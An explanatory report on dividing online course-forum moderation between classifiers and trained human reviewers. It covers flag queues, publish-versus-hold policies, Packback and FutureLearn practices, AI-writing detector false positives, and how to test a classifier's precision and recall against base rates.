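# Combining automated moderation with trained human reviewers in online course discussion

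## What software and trained reviewers do in course discussions

Moderating an online course discussion means reading what students post, deciding whether it breaks the forum's rules, and acting if it does. Universities and course companies increasingly split this work between software, which can scan every post within seconds, and people, who read far fewer posts but understand them better. The forums range from a board for thirty enrolled students to the comment threads of a massive open online course (MOOC), which almost anyone can join, usually for free. Students use them to ask about homework, answer one another and argue over the readings. Instructors and teaching assistants read the posts too, sometimes with help from keen students.

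Course forums can produce more messages than staff can read. Georgia Tech's online class on knowledge-based AI had only hundreds of students in autumn 2014, but they posted thousands of messages and overwhelmed the teaching staff, according to *AI-Powered Learning* (2020). Open courses can get far more. The blog Degree of Freedom calculated that Justice, an edX course with 60,000 registrations, would gain 12,000 threads a week if a tenth of those registered posted the public replies to two prompts that each week's assignment included. *Learning about social learning in MOOCs* (2013) examined one large provider's courses in the summer of 2013 and found that at least 30% produced new threads faster than staff or students could read them. In smaller courses, the problem is more often timing. In a mathematics class described in *AI Meets Mathematics Education* (2026), 154 active forum users asked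 569 questions between the start of the autumn 2025 semester and late November. That total was manageable, but the questions clustered before deadlines and at weekends, when instructors tend to be away.

*Best Practices for Moderating Course Discussions*, the guidance for Open edX, the open-source software behind edX and many other course sites, asks each moderator of a large MOOC forum for at least five hours a week. Some of these moderators are students, whom a course can make "Community TAs" with the same power to edit and delete posts as staff moderators. Open SU, the students' association of Britain's Open University, relies on student volunteers who train through self-study with practice cases and a live session, then spend about two hours a week in a forum. Its forums are mostly for social and welfare purposes and are separate from the university's teaching. People in these roles count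 as *reviewers* here because they are trained in the forum's rules and decide what happens to posts flagged by people or software.

### What needs moderating

Course discussions can become abusive. Ebrahim Afsah of the University of Copenhagen let the students in a Coursera course on constitutional struggles in the Muslim world moderate themselves. UBC Flexible Learning's *MOOC instructor searches for the right amount of online moderation* (2014) describes how the discussion turned to personal attacks, religious bigotry and thinly veiled calls for violence. In the second week, Afsah took over moderation and banned four students from posting. Some of the other students objected to the stricter moderation.

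Most course forums contain little abuse. *Cyberincivility in the Massive Open Online Course Learning Environment* (Park, 2018) reports that a team of coders marked 12% of 8,705 posts from a medical neuroscience MOOC as uncivil. But their codebook counted terse replies, spelling mistakes and off-topic posts as incivility. Only 35 of the 1,509 instances they recorded were aggression, and they found no slurs, personal attacks or threats. In *Automated Identification of Verbally Abusive Behaviors in Online Discussions*, Joksimović, Baker and colleagues (2019) labelled 122 of 4,039 messages in another MOOC, about 3%, as negative. That label was also broader than abuse, because it included hostility toward the course, the instructor or the platform.

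Neither figure is quite a *base rate*, which is the share of all posts that break the forum's written rules (*violations*). For example, if 300 of a course's 10,000 posts were violations, the base rate would be 3%.

Spam arrives in bursts. Open edX's *Anti-spam measures for discussion forum* describes an attack on one large site in which scammers posted up to 200 times an hour for several weeks, under usernames that combined instructors' names with words like "admin". Other violations are rare outside education. A correct answer to a graded problem would be helpful almost anywhere else online, but in a course forum it may break the honour code, and Open edX tells moderators to edit it out promptly. A student may also plagiarise a paragraph that is polite and on topic. A student who hints at self-harm has usually broken no rule, but somebody who can help should read the post quickly.

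### How a course forum differs from social media

Students in a course may need to post for marks, as the Justice students did, whereas people on a social network can generally leave a thread they dislike. A student whose post is wrongly hidden can therefore lose marks as well as readers. Authors are also easier to identify. Park notes that a closed university course gives participants less anonymity than a MOOC does, but there are exceptions. Wikimedia's *Steward or Custodian?* describes a course site that lets learners enrol under pseudonyms. Its owners plan to cover more than 100 languages and expect abuse that they cannot police in all of them.

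The person who removes a student's post may later grade that student's exam. Joksimović and colleagues' labels counted hostility toward an instructor as negative, so a system trained on such labels could end up screening out criticism of instructors. Training for human moderators can also favor removing criticism of those in charge. One of Open SU's practice messages accuses the moderators of abusing their position by removing acceptable posts, and the recommended response is to delete the message and refer the matter to association staff.

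Students must also be able to quote and discuss offensive material. A history class quotes propaganda, a law class reads out threats, and a linguistics class discusses slurs as words. Philosophers distinguish *using* a word from *mentioning* it, and Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, list education among the settings where people have good reason to mention harmful language. Courses also need room for strong disagreement. Reviewers following Open SU's training would leave up a message that calls Darwin misguided and God a human invention, even if someone complained.

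### One post, from submission to appeal

Suppose a student invites classmates to a WhatsApp study group the night before a deadline. In April 2026, Tiberi (2026), in *[Proposal] Discussion Feature Additions*, proposed a design for Open edX that shows what might happen next. The design covers only spam and scams, but a system for handling abuse could work the same way.

The forum first runs checks that need little computation, looking for outside links, contact details, more than five posts in a day, a username that imitates staff, or a word on a watch list. A post that trips none of them appears in the discussion. The WhatsApp link trips one, so the forum sends the text to a *classifier*, software that assigns a post a label or a score for how likely it is to break a rule. The classifier may be a small model trained on labelled examples or a large language model with the rules in its prompt.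 Suppose it returns 0.8. If its scores are *calibrated*, they match observed frequencies, so about 80 in 100 posts with that score are violations. This course has set its *threshold*, the score at which the forum handles a post differently, at 0.7. The forum therefore flags the invitation and hides it from other students, while its author sees a neutral notice that the post is under review. A *flag* is a request for review, not a finding that the student did anything wrong, and a classmate can also raise one by clicking "report".

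The software has left the lasting decision to a person, which is called *deferral*. The invitation joins a queue, where *triage* (ordering cases by urgency) should put a post that hints at suicide well ahead of it. A reviewer then reads the invitation alongside the rest of the thread, the author's history and any earlier flags. The author has asked ordinary questions about regression for six weeks and is unlikely to be a scammer, so the reviewer restores the post.

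If the course banned outside groups, the reviewer might instead "soft-delete" the invitation, hiding it but keeping it recoverable, and tell the student why. If the link led to a fake investment scheme run under the instructor's name, the reviewer would also escalate the case to someone with authority over safety, discipline or grades. The forum logs each action. A student who disagrees with the decision can appeal, ideally to a different person. Tiberi's proposal has no appeal step, although a recoverable post and a log are much of what an appeal would need.

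Reviewers who check only flagged posts don't see the violations that the software missed. To find these, a course needs an *audit sample*, a set of posts drawn by a known rule, such as every hundredth unflagged post, and checked independently. By auditing both flagged and unflagged posts, staff can estimate *recall*, the share of violations that the system flags, which drops when the system misses politely worded insults. They can also estimate *precision*, the share of flagged posts that are violations, which drops when the system flags posts about study groups as scams. The *false positive rate* is the share of acceptable posts that the system flags, so it describes the risk to a student who has followed the rules.

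### Three ways to divide the work

Software can act alone, with people auditing its decisions afterwards. edX has written code that does this for spam. In *feat*, a change merged on 9 February, the developer jcapphelix (2026) added an optional switch that soft-deletes posts, as well as flagging them, when an AI model labels them spam. Staff can still check the deletions, but only after the posts have been removed.

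More commonly, software flags posts and people decide what to do with them. Schluger, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions*, report that a flagged post usually stays public until a moderator gets to it, so readers may see a harmful post before the moderator does. Some sites instead hold every comment for approval, which takes so much labour that the *New York Times*, even with algorithmic help, opened only its top stories to comments, for eight hours on weekdays. Tiberi's design falls in between, since software hides the post at once and a person decides whether to restore it. The delay matters more in a course than under a news story, because a homework question restored after the deadline is of little use to the student who asked it.

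People can also make all the moderation decisions, with software only supplying information. In *Needling Through the Threads*, Liu, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2026) describe how they built Needle, a tool that charts activity, votes and toxicity scores across Reddit discussions, and tried it with ten moderators. Needle doesn't remove anything itself, so a moderator who sees a spike on a chart opens that branch of the conversation and decides what, if anything, to do.

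Researchers use the term "human-in-the-loop" inconsistently. Tiberi uses it for software that hides posts until a person reviews them, and Liu and colleagues use it for charts that a moderator may ignore. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) notes that the term often refers to people giving feedback to improve a model during training, and uses "algorithm-in-the-loop" for software that advises a human decision-maker. In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) propose sorting systems by who is in control. A human-in-the-loop system makes the decisions and takes human corrections, while in an "AI-in-the-loop" system a person decides with the software's support. Needle clearly fits the second label. A flag queue is harder to place, because the reviewer makes the final decision on every flagged post but the classifier determines which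 posts the reviewer sees.

Here *human-in-the-loop* means a design in which a person takes part in a decision that software has prepared or could make alone, as the reviewer did in restoring the study-group invitation. The definition is deliberately loose, so it is worth asking what the person can change, and when, in any product with this label.

### Why neither part is enough

Human reviewers can't always keep up with the volume of spam. During the Open edX attack, staff deleted spam by hand until they fell behind. At half a minute per post, one person would have needed an hour and forty minutes to clear an hour's worth of it. Simple filters didn't solve the problem either, because when the team hid posts with WhatsApp links, the scammers switched to link shorteners, Google Docs and QR codes inside images. Automated moderation can also spare people from seeing horrific material, which EFF,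 a digital-rights group critical of such moderation, considers its main benefit.

Classifiers often misjudge comments when context matters, and newer models still have this problem. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) compared language models with crowd raters on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments the raters considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those that used it four or more times. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. Replies tend to address someone, especially deeper in a thread, so the false flags are concentrated in long exchanges. Showing the model the comment being answered did not fix this. Nobody has shown that the pattern holds in courses, but if it does, the long exchanges that instructors most want to see would draw the most false flags.

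Quotation causes a related error. In 2024, Gligorić and colleagues tested GPT-4 on replies written to rebut hate speech and misinformation. It labelled about 9% of the replies to hate speech as hateful and 10% of the replies to misinformation as misinformation. Prompts that taught the difference between use and mention reduced such mistakes. The exact rates are now out of date. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed. None reliably agreed with annotators from those communities. Adding explicit definitions to the prompt changed the models' justifications more than their answers. The systems were older ones, including GPT-4o, but any model would face part of the difficulty, because the same sentence can be friendly or vicious depending on who wrote it, and the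 text alone may not show which it is.

A trained reviewer can read back through the thread or ask questions. Open SU tells moderators who are unsure about a message to hide it temporarily and confer with colleagues. But reviewers are fallible. One Open SU exercise recommends deleting a message that ends "Why don't you read my message again?", while another recommends leaving up a post that calls someone's messages extremely patronising and adding a reminder of the rules. Many sensible readers would have made the opposite decision in each case. Reviewers can also defer too readily to an automated flag, a tendency known as automation bias.

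Direct evidence from course forums is limited. Joksimović and colleagues wrote in 2019 that little work had been done on detecting abuse there, and they trained their own classifier on data from a single course with 122 negative messages. Given a random negative message and a random ordinary one, it would score the negative one higher about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The larger and newer studies use news comments, Reddit and Twitter, where posts are not graded.

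## Choosing which decisions software may make and which need a person

Moderating a single post involves several decisions. For the study-group invitation, these were how to label it, whether to hide it, what to tell its author, and whether to restore it. In a graded forum, there is also the decision of whether the post earns credit. A course can give some of these decisions to software and keep others for people, so a policy like "software handles spam" is too vague to be much use because it doesn't specify which decisions software makes. Expelling a student for posting a harmless link is a much larger mistake than hiding the link for an hour.

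### Four questions to ask about each decision

Staff can start by asking how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A scam left up may cost a student money, while a student whose genuine question is taken down goes without an answer and may lose marks. They should then ask whether anyone could undo the mistake. Staff can restore a soft-deleted post, but they can't easily take back an accusation of cheating. They should also ask how much the decision depends on context outside the post, such as what it was replying to or what the class read that week. Finally, they should ask how quickly harm builds up while the post waits for a person to review it.

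Software can act alone when mistakes do little harm, staff can reverse them, and the text is usually enough to judge the post. When a post is urgent but hard to judge, software can take a temporary step, such as hiding it or alerting someone, and leave the final decision to a person. A person should decide first whenever a mistake could do a student lasting harm, such as a misconduct record. Other posts can stay visible while they wait for review. This is a rule of thumb, and courses will reasonably disagree about some of the entries below.

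| Kind of post | Harm if the decision is wrong | Can staff undo it? | Context needed | Urgency | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Fraud if missed; a lost link or question if wrongly removed | Yes, with soft deletion | Little for mass posting, more for a single link | High during an attack | Software hides mass posts and people audit them; a person judges single doubtful posts |
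| Profanity | Mild offence if missed; a lost quotation if wrongly removed | Usually | High when the word may be a quotation | Low | Software flags, a person decides |
| Off-topic question | Small, unless a deadline is near | Yes | Some, because the rule varies by course | Low | Software suggests a better place and the author chooses; a person makes any removal |
| Personal attack | Humiliation if missed; silenced criticism if wrongly removed | The post, yes; the humiliation, no | High | High | Software flags and may hide clear cases, a person decides soon |
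| Suspected AI-written text | Unearned credit if missed; a false accusation if wrong | Hardly, once it affects grades | High, and the text may never settle it | Low | A person, using evidence beyond the detector |
| Threat | Injury if missed; an investigation over a joke or quotation if wrong | Often not | High | Immediate | Software alerts someone and may hide the post, a trained person decides |

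Spam comes closest to a job for software alone. Open edX reports that in the attack described earlier, the spammers called the forum's programming interface directly and replied to new threads at once, exploiting a default setting that sends notifications. Hiding such a reply an hour later does nothing for a student who has already read the notification. But some of what forums call spam needs judgement. FutureLearn's *Code of conduct*, the rules of a large online course platform, applies the word to identical comments posted repeatedly, which software can count, and also to persistent campaigning and comments unrelated to the course. Forums can also reduce some of the harm without removing posts. Open edX's *Smaller Changes (Potpourri)* describes a label that appears when a reader points at a username, so a scammer posing as an instructor shows up as an ordinary learner.

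The rules on profanity and off-topic questions depend heavily on the forum. Many American universities use Packback's discussion platform for graded questions and answers. According to Packback's *An overview of the "Profanity/Offensive language" moderation reason*, moderators dismiss a profanity flag only if the student is quoting a cited source, so someone has to look for the citation. A linguistics student who discussed a slur as a word, without quoting anybody, would seem to fail this test. Packback also removes questions like "When is the next test" because it reserves the forum for concepts, according to *An overview of the "Class Specific, Rather Than Concept-Focused" moderation reason*. That question would be acceptable on most course boards, and a classifier could not tell from the wording alone that Packback forbids it.

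FutureLearn defines personal attacks broadly to include any negative comment about someone personally, such as a remark on how a lecturer looks in a video. Applying this definition still requires distinguishing criticism of a person from criticism of their argument. Under the Open University's *Graduate School Team guidelines*, at least three staff consider a reported post before anyone acts on it, with a separate process for clear hate speech and attacks on individuals. Having three people read each report is practical there because removals are rare, but staff on a busy undergraduate forum would struggle to do the same.

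### Why a reviewer helps less with suspected AI writing

A human reviewer helps least in deciding whether a student used AI. The detector described in Packback's *Overview of the "Post may have been generated by AI" Reason* measures how predictable each word is, given the words before it, and a moderator then reviews the post. But the moderator sees the same bland paragraph the detector scored, and usually can't tell from it who wrote it. Packback concedes that people sometimes write predictably. It advises students who wrote their own posts to make the prose less "expected" by adding personal anecdotes and more unusual words. That may get a post republished, but a student who had used AI could make the same edits.

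Colleges can also misread the detector's accuracy. SJR State's *Packback* (2024), a college help page, gives a false positive rate of 0.04% and concludes that a flagged student is 99.96% certain to have used AI. This confuses the false positive rate with the share of flagged posts that are human-written, which depends on how many students use AI. If the 0.04% rate is accurate, a course with 10,000 posts would have about four false flags. If AI wrote 100 of the posts and the detector caught 50, roughly 7% of the flagged posts would be human-written. If AI wrote only ten and the detector caught five, 44% would be.

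Turnitin, which makes a widely used detector, acknowledged in 2023 that its software wrongly flagged 4% of human-written sentences, according to the ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*. That figure is old, but the company sensibly advised against using a detector as the sole basis for action against a student. The Young Reporter's *AI detection tools spark false plagiarism fears among university students* (2026) describes how Chris, a nursing student in Hong Kong, failed a course in 2025 after a detector flagged a project. Chris insisted the work was original but lost an appeal and had to retake the course with a reputation for dishonesty. The case involved a project rather than a forum post, but a course that sends forum flags to a misconduct office exposes students to the same risk.

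### Publish, review or hold

Course staff must also decide what other students see before a reviewer arrives. They can publish everything and wait for reports, publish everything and check it soon afterwards, or hold posts until someone approves them.

When moderators wait for reports, authors face no delay and few are silenced, but a harmful post stays up until somebody complains and a reviewer gets to the complaint. According to one reply in Khan Academy's support thread *Flagged Posts*, reviewers reach most newly posted spam within 48 hours of a flag. A user answers that questions they flagged six days earlier are apparently still waiting. Posts that offend nobody, like a polite plagiarised paragraph, may never draw a report. The forum software Discourse reduces readers' exposure by hiding a post once three users have flagged it, although readers can still click to see it. But this also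 lets three classmates who dislike an opinion hide it before any moderator has looked.

Publishing posts first and checking them soon afterwards also spares authors the wait, and they lose a post only after someone has reviewed it. How long readers are exposed to a problem post depends on how much the checker misses and how quickly staff clear the queue. The International Press Institute advises newsrooms that this approach may be enough where problem posts are unlikely, and notes that comments need to appear quickly for a lively exchange. The approach is probably enough for most course forums, since Park and Joksimović's team found little abuse in the MOOCs they studied.

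Holding every post for review protects readers best, but in a course with 10,000 posts and 300 violations, 9,700 acceptable posts would wait so that reviewers could catch the other 300. At half a minute per post, the reading would take 83 hours, or about seven hours a week over a twelve-week term. Many courses could find that time, but they would have more trouble finding a reviewer for Sunday night, when students are asking about Monday's homework.

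*Post Approvals in Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) examines how holding posts for approval affects conversation on Facebook. It covers 8,767 groups that began requiring approval for members' posts in 2021, most of them matched with similar groups that had not. Published posts fell from about 80 a day to 30. Group leaders approved about 63% of submissions, and daily submissions fell from 76 on the first day to 58 four weeks later. Comments per published post rose from 7.6 to 13.4. The share of posts that readers reported fell from 0.75% to 0.10%, compared with a fall from 0.78% to 0.60% in the matched groups.

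The owner of a hobby group would probably be pleased with that, but an instructor might not be, because total comments also fell, from 402 a day to 233. The data also don't show whether the posts that members stopped submitting were bad ones, since a moderation queue has no record of a nervous student who decides not to ask. The groups had often adopted approval after a surge of trouble, so the matching may not have removed every difference between them and the others. After four weeks, leaders spent no more time in their groups than before, but the share they spent on moderation tools rose from 25% to about 45%, and the groups tended to appoint more leaders.

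Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, found milder side effects on 17 language editions of Wikipedia. Approval kept many bad edits out of public view, with little sign that people contributed less overall, although editors without accounts may have contributed less. The Wikipedias typically held edits only from people with no account or a short record, whereas the Facebook groups held posts from all ordinary members, which may explain much of the difference. Encyclopedia edits also don't usually need a quick reply. For edits by people without accounts, the median wait was two hours on the German Wikipedia, which had 19,994 reviewers, but on the Russian one, which had 2,422, it was more than 13 days, too long for a homework forum to be useful.

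Courses shouldn't expect hiding posts to improve students' behaviour. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, in which filters changed what people could see but not how they behaved.

For most courses, the best default is to publish posts and review them soon afterwards, hiding only the riskiest until a person has looked at them. Tiberi's proposal for Open edX would do this with likely scams. 360Learning's *Activate AI moderation in forums* describes a workplace-training platform where software archives any comment it classes as harmful and emails administrators, who can restore it. The company estimates a false positive rate of 0.2%. At that rate, the software would wrongly archive about 19 of the 9,700 acceptable posts in the invented course, which would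 be tolerable if someone restored them the same evening. A course could also borrow Wikipedia's approach and hold links from new accounts, but nearly every account is new in the first week.

### How Packback and FutureLearn divide the work

Packback publishes first and reviews afterwards. The company sets out the process in Packback's *How is AI used in Flagging?* and two companion pages, *The Flag to Moderation Process* and *How will I know my post was flagged?*:

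1. While the student is writing, a feature called Instant Feedback warns if the post may attract a flag.
2. The student publishes the post. Within moments, algorithms check the text and flag possible violations. Classmates, teaching assistants and instructors can flag it too.
3. The flagged post stays visible and keeps full credit, with a banner telling the student about the flag.
4. A moderator employed by Packback reads the post and either dismisses the flag or confirms it.
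5. If the moderator confirms the flag, Packback hides the post, withdraws its credit and sends the student the reason, with advice on how to fix it.
6. The student can edit and republish the post, which returns under its original date and goes through the same checks again. It earns full credit if the student republishes before the instructor collects the grades for that deadline.

With this order, a mistaken flag does the student little harm beyond some worry. Keeping the original date is also a good idea, and any course that hides graded posts could copy it. But a correctly flagged insult stays visible to the whole class until a moderator gets to it. This order therefore suits badly phrased questions much better than abuse, though Packback describes the same process for both.

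Packback does not automatically flag posts by instructors and teaching assistants because it believes its AI should defer to them. A sarcastic reply from an instructor would be reviewed only if someone reported it, and a student might well hesitate to. Yet instructors don't fully control the forum. They can remove posts themselves, but Packback directs them to its support team if they want a student's post reinstated.

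This account of Packback's moderation comes from the company itself, and its performance figures are old. Packback (2016) promised a review within 24 hours and reported that moderators dismissed 44% of the algorithm's flags. It also reported that the algorithm missed only 2.1% of the posts that moderators removed, but this figure leaves out violations that neither the algorithm nor any person noticed. The algorithm then looked for things like missing question marks and openings such as "What is the definition of", so the figures are weak evidence of how the current system performs. In its introduction to auto-flagging, Packback argues for automation by estimating that reviewing discussions by hand would take professors almost four hours a week.

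Universities still use Packback. Texas A&M University's *Packback Change for Fall 2026* describes it as auto-moderating discussions, and Texas State University similarly describes flags and company moderators. Independent researchers have mostly studied other aspects of the product. EDLI (2023), a team at Michigan State University, found no improvement in grades or log-ins in courses that used Packback. The comparison was weak because most of the courses without Packback were different classes in the same department, and few had active discussions. *A Validation of AI-Enabled Discussion Platform Metrics and Relationships to Student Efforts* compared an AI-generated score with human ways of judging students' effort.

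Two studies from 2026 examined how students responded to Packback. Colclasure, Greig and colleagues (2026), in *Student Experience of AI-Driven Discussion Boards in an Undergraduate Course*, surveyed 96 students, who found the platform efficient and dependable but were neutral about its appeal. *AI-Supported Forums and the Paradox of Social Presence* reports that Packback users posted significantly less than students on Canvas, a conventional course site, and expressed less emotion and group feeling. The automated feedback seemed to make the exchanges feel less authentic. None of this work was designed to measure how often the moderators were right, which would require an audit sample.

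FutureLearn relies on its users to find problem comments. A learner or educator flags a comment and picks a reason. The comment stays visible until a specialist agency, which works around the clock every day of the year, reviews it. If the comment broke the code of conduct, the agency removes it and the author gets an automatic email. An Open University guide to FutureLearn tells staff to report any comment they are unsure about, because moderators respond only to reports. That advice matters more now that most of FutureLearn's short courses are available continuously, often with no educator taking part in the discussion.

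The agency's round-the-clock cover deals with the Sunday-night problem, which a teaching team can rarely do alone. But the agency can't shorten the time before somebody reports a comment, which could be weeks in a quiet thread. Packback's algorithms check every post without waiting for a complaint, but they also flag many more harmless ones. A course that could afford both might reasonably want software looking for problems and a reviewer on duty at all hours.

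### Different deciders apply different standards

So far a "wrong" decision has meant one that departs from the forum's rules, which assumes that everyone reads those rules the same way. Barnoy (2026), in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, tested this assumption with real comments from the news portal AOL. OpenWeb, which runs AOL's comment sections, supplied ten uncivil comments, two each for violence, doxxing (exposing private details), hate speech, sexual explicitness and personal attacks, along with what its AI system and paid moderators had originally done with each one. Then 863 registered users said whether they would keep or remove the comments, making 8,588 decisions in all.

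The users chose to keep the comments 66% of the time. Of the ten comments, the AI workflow leaned towards publishing seven (70%), and the professionals published five (50%). The AI and the professionals agreed on six of the ten, which is barely better than chance, since choosing seven and five comments at random would give agreement on five on average.

Users matched the AI in 65% of their decisions and the professionals in 54%. This gap is weak evidence that the software understood the community better than the paid staff did, because it comes entirely from four of the ten comments. On the other six, the AI and the professionals made the same decision, so a user who matched one also matched the other. On three of the four, the AI published the comment, the professionals blocked it, and most users agreed with the AI. On the fourth, a hate speech comment, users split almost evenly. Having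 863 users gives a precise estimate of opinion on these ten comments, but a different ten might have produced a different gap, or none.

The results by category are also unreliable. Users would have kept one of the two violent comments 82% of the time and the other 51%, so their average is a poor guide to violent comments in general. OpenWeb also chose the comments, in consultation with the research team, as typical examples of violations, so the results can't show how often each decider makes mistakes on ordinary posts.

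The lack of context is a bigger problem for anyone running a course. Users saw only the text, without the author's name, the thread or the article above it, while the AI and the professionals had made their decisions in OpenWeb's working system. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect what people knew rather than how strict they were. The AI's decision to publish was also provisional, because the comment went up but was also sent to a moderator to check. Being lenient was therefore less risky for the software than for the professionals, who made the final decision.

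Still, ten comments are enough to show that these three deciders were not interchangeable, and the users' reasons help explain why. When users kept a comment, they said 38% of the time that it wasn't toxic and 35% of the time that it was toxic but didn't deserve removal. People can agree that a post is toxic and disagree about what to do with it. A classifier trained to recognise toxicity only estimates whether a post is toxic. If the forum hides every post above a certain score, the person who set that threshold decided which posts to hide.

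Choosing who decides therefore also means choosing a standard. The professionals in Barnoy's study worked for a company that had to manage legal and commercial risks, while the users had no such responsibility. A course that hands moderation to Packback's staff gets Packback's idea of a good discussion. In 2016 the company warned that forums that opted out of its moderation tended to fill up with questions about specific homework problems, which many instructors would consider a proper use of a forum.

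Before term starts, an instructor can find out where people's judgements of posts differ. The instructor, a teaching assistant, a few former students and any outside reviewers could each judge the same fifty posts from an earlier year, with the threads attached. For each post, they should record separately whether it broke a rule and what should happen to it. If they disagree about whether a post broke a rule, the rule probably needs rewriting. If they disagree only about the remedy, the instructor should choose one and record it before anyone uses the judgements to train or test a classifier.

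## Testing a classifier on students' posts

A classifier that does well on news comments can do badly in a computing course, where it may mistake a technical phrase such as "kill child processes" for violent language. Staff should test it on posts from their own forum before it hides any. People label a sample of posts according to the written rules, then compare the software's labels with theirs. A product with impressive performance figures needs the same test, because the vendor measured them on other people's posts.

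### From written rules to labelled posts

A rule like "be respectful" is too vague for labelling posts. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to apply whatever written policy it receives. Each of their policies defines the harm, lists what breaks the rule and what is exempt, and gives some borderline examples. A course could write its rule on personal attacks the same way. The rule might cover insults aimed at another participant, exempt quotations from the readings, and include a few real borderline posts, some that break the rule and some that don't.

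Staff should draw the test posts at random from the forum's most recent full term, because introductions in the first week differ from threads the night before an exam. A new course can borrow posts from a similar course and replace them as its own students post. Labellers need the thread title and earlier replies, since reviewers will see those too.

Two trained people should then label every post without seeing each other's answers or the software's. *AI-assisted analysis of content, structure, and sentiment in MOOC discussion forums*, by a team at MIT, shows how much work this takes. The team wanted to label about 82,000 posts from 11 runs of two introductory Python MOOCs by topic, by role in the thread and by emotion. Every member first labelled the same 50 posts, and they wrote guidelines together. They then labelled batches of 250, 300 and 350, with two people to a post, and met to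 settle disagreements and amend the guidelines. This gave them 950 labelled posts, a little over 1% of the total.

On the usual measures of agreement, Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The MIT team's alphas were 0.63 for topic and role and 0.53 for emotion, well below the 0.8 that researchers generally consider very good. When violations are rare, the raw percentage of matching labels can be high even when agreement is weak by these measures. The two coders working with Joksimović and colleagues agreed on 96.6% of labels before they split the remaining messages between them. But if each coder marked about 3% of messages as negative, they would have agreed on 94% by chance, and kappa would be only about 0.4.

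Labellers can settle disagreements by talking them through or asking a third person, but they should keep both original labels. If two trained people disagreed about a post, the software should probably pass similar posts to a reviewer.

A language model can help find vague wording early. Chakrabarti and colleagues had a model reword each policy without changing its meaning, used software to label the same posts under both versions, and read only the posts whose labels differed. They revised the policy until the two sets of labels nearly matched. An instructor could do this in an afternoon with a page of forum rules. People still need to label posts themselves, because if the software misreads both versions in the same way, the labels will match and no one will review those posts.

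### Setting aside a test set

Staff should set aside some of the labelled posts as a test set before anyone trains a model or adjusts a prompt, and should not use it until the design is finished. Each time someone rewords a prompt to fix a mistake on a test post, the test becomes easier to pass and less informative, just as it would if a model were trained on that post.

All of a student's posts should go in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise, a classifier trained on some of a student's complaints might recognise that student's phrasing in the test set and appear better at spotting hostility than it is. Joksimović and colleagues took this precaution with their 122 negative messages, which came from only 82 students. Threads should stay together for the same reason.

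Recall is hard to measure when violations are rare. At a base rate of 1%, a random sample of 1,000 posts contains about ten violations. If the classifier caught eight of them, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The same sample would give the false positive rate to within about one and a half percentage points, because it contains about 990 acceptable posts. Staff can estimate recall more precisely by adding violations from earlier terms. If the classifier caught 80 of 100, the range would narrow to between 71% and 87%. But somebody had to notice those old violations, so they are probably more blatant than average and will make the estimate of recall too high.

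### Why "95% accurate" can mislead

Suppose the invented course of 10,000 posts has 100 violations, not 300. A base rate of 1% is plausible for a forum that allows complaints about the course, which Joksimović and colleagues counted in their 3%. The classifier has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 80 | 20 | 100 |
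| Acceptable posts | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

The classifier is right about 9,485 of the 10,000 posts, so a vendor could truthfully call it 95% accurate, but software that flagged nothing would be 99% accurate. Only 80 of the 575 posts the classifier flags are violations, so its precision is about 14%. Acceptable posts outnumber violations 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging even one in 20 of them produces most of the flags.

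Precision depends on the base rate of violations in the forum as well as on the classifier. With 300 violations, the same software would flag 240 of them and 485 acceptable posts, for a precision of 33%. On a test set of 100 violations and 100 acceptable posts, its precision would be 94%. Anyone comparing products should therefore ask for the recall and the false positive rate, and for the base rate behind any precision figure.

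A classifier with a precision of 14% could still be useful. At half a minute per post, a reviewer could read all 575 flagged posts in under five hours, compared with 83 hours for the whole forum. But if the software deleted the flagged posts without review, 495 of the 575 deletions would be mistakes.

Overall figures can also hide differences between kinds of violation. The 80 violations the software caught might include all 60 spam posts but only 20 of the 40 personal attacks. In tests by Chakrabarti and colleagues, GPT-4o caught 93% of the posts that broke a self-harm policy but only 17% of those that broke a harassment policy. Staff should report errors separately for each rule, even if some of the numbers are small.

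### How well classifiers have worked on course posts

Before 2025, researchers mostly trained fairly small models on hand-labelled posts. In 2019, Joksimović and colleagues built an abuse classifier that used features such as each message's word counts, measures of emotion and place in the thread. It was 85% accurate, whereas flagging nothing would have been 97% accurate. The paper also reports an F1 score of 0.89 (F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1). This presumably averages in the ordinary messages, which are much easier to get right than the negative ones. An accuracy of 85% implies about 600 mistakes, so even if the classifier had caught all 122 negative messages, at most 17% of its flags would have been correct, and F1 for those messages would have been below 0.3.

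The best predictor of a negative message was an earlier negative message in the same thread. The researchers had human labels for the earlier messages, but a live forum would often have only the software's predictions. In a version that also counted two-word phrases, another predictor was "dr baker", evidently the instructor's name. This made remarks about the instructor more likely to be flagged, and the phrase would be useless in a course taught by someone else.

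Classifiers did better at finding posts that needed a quick reply, which are much more common than abuse. In *Which Hammer should I Use?*, Sha, Raković and colleagues used 29,604 posts from 11 Stanford online courses. People had rated each post's urgency from 1 to 7, and the researchers treated the 22% rated 4 or higher as urgent. Labelling every post as not urgent would have been 78% accurate. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was 89% accurate, and models built on BERT, an early language model, reached 92%. One of the random forest's most useful inputs was the number of views a post had received, which doesn't help with a post that has just gone up.

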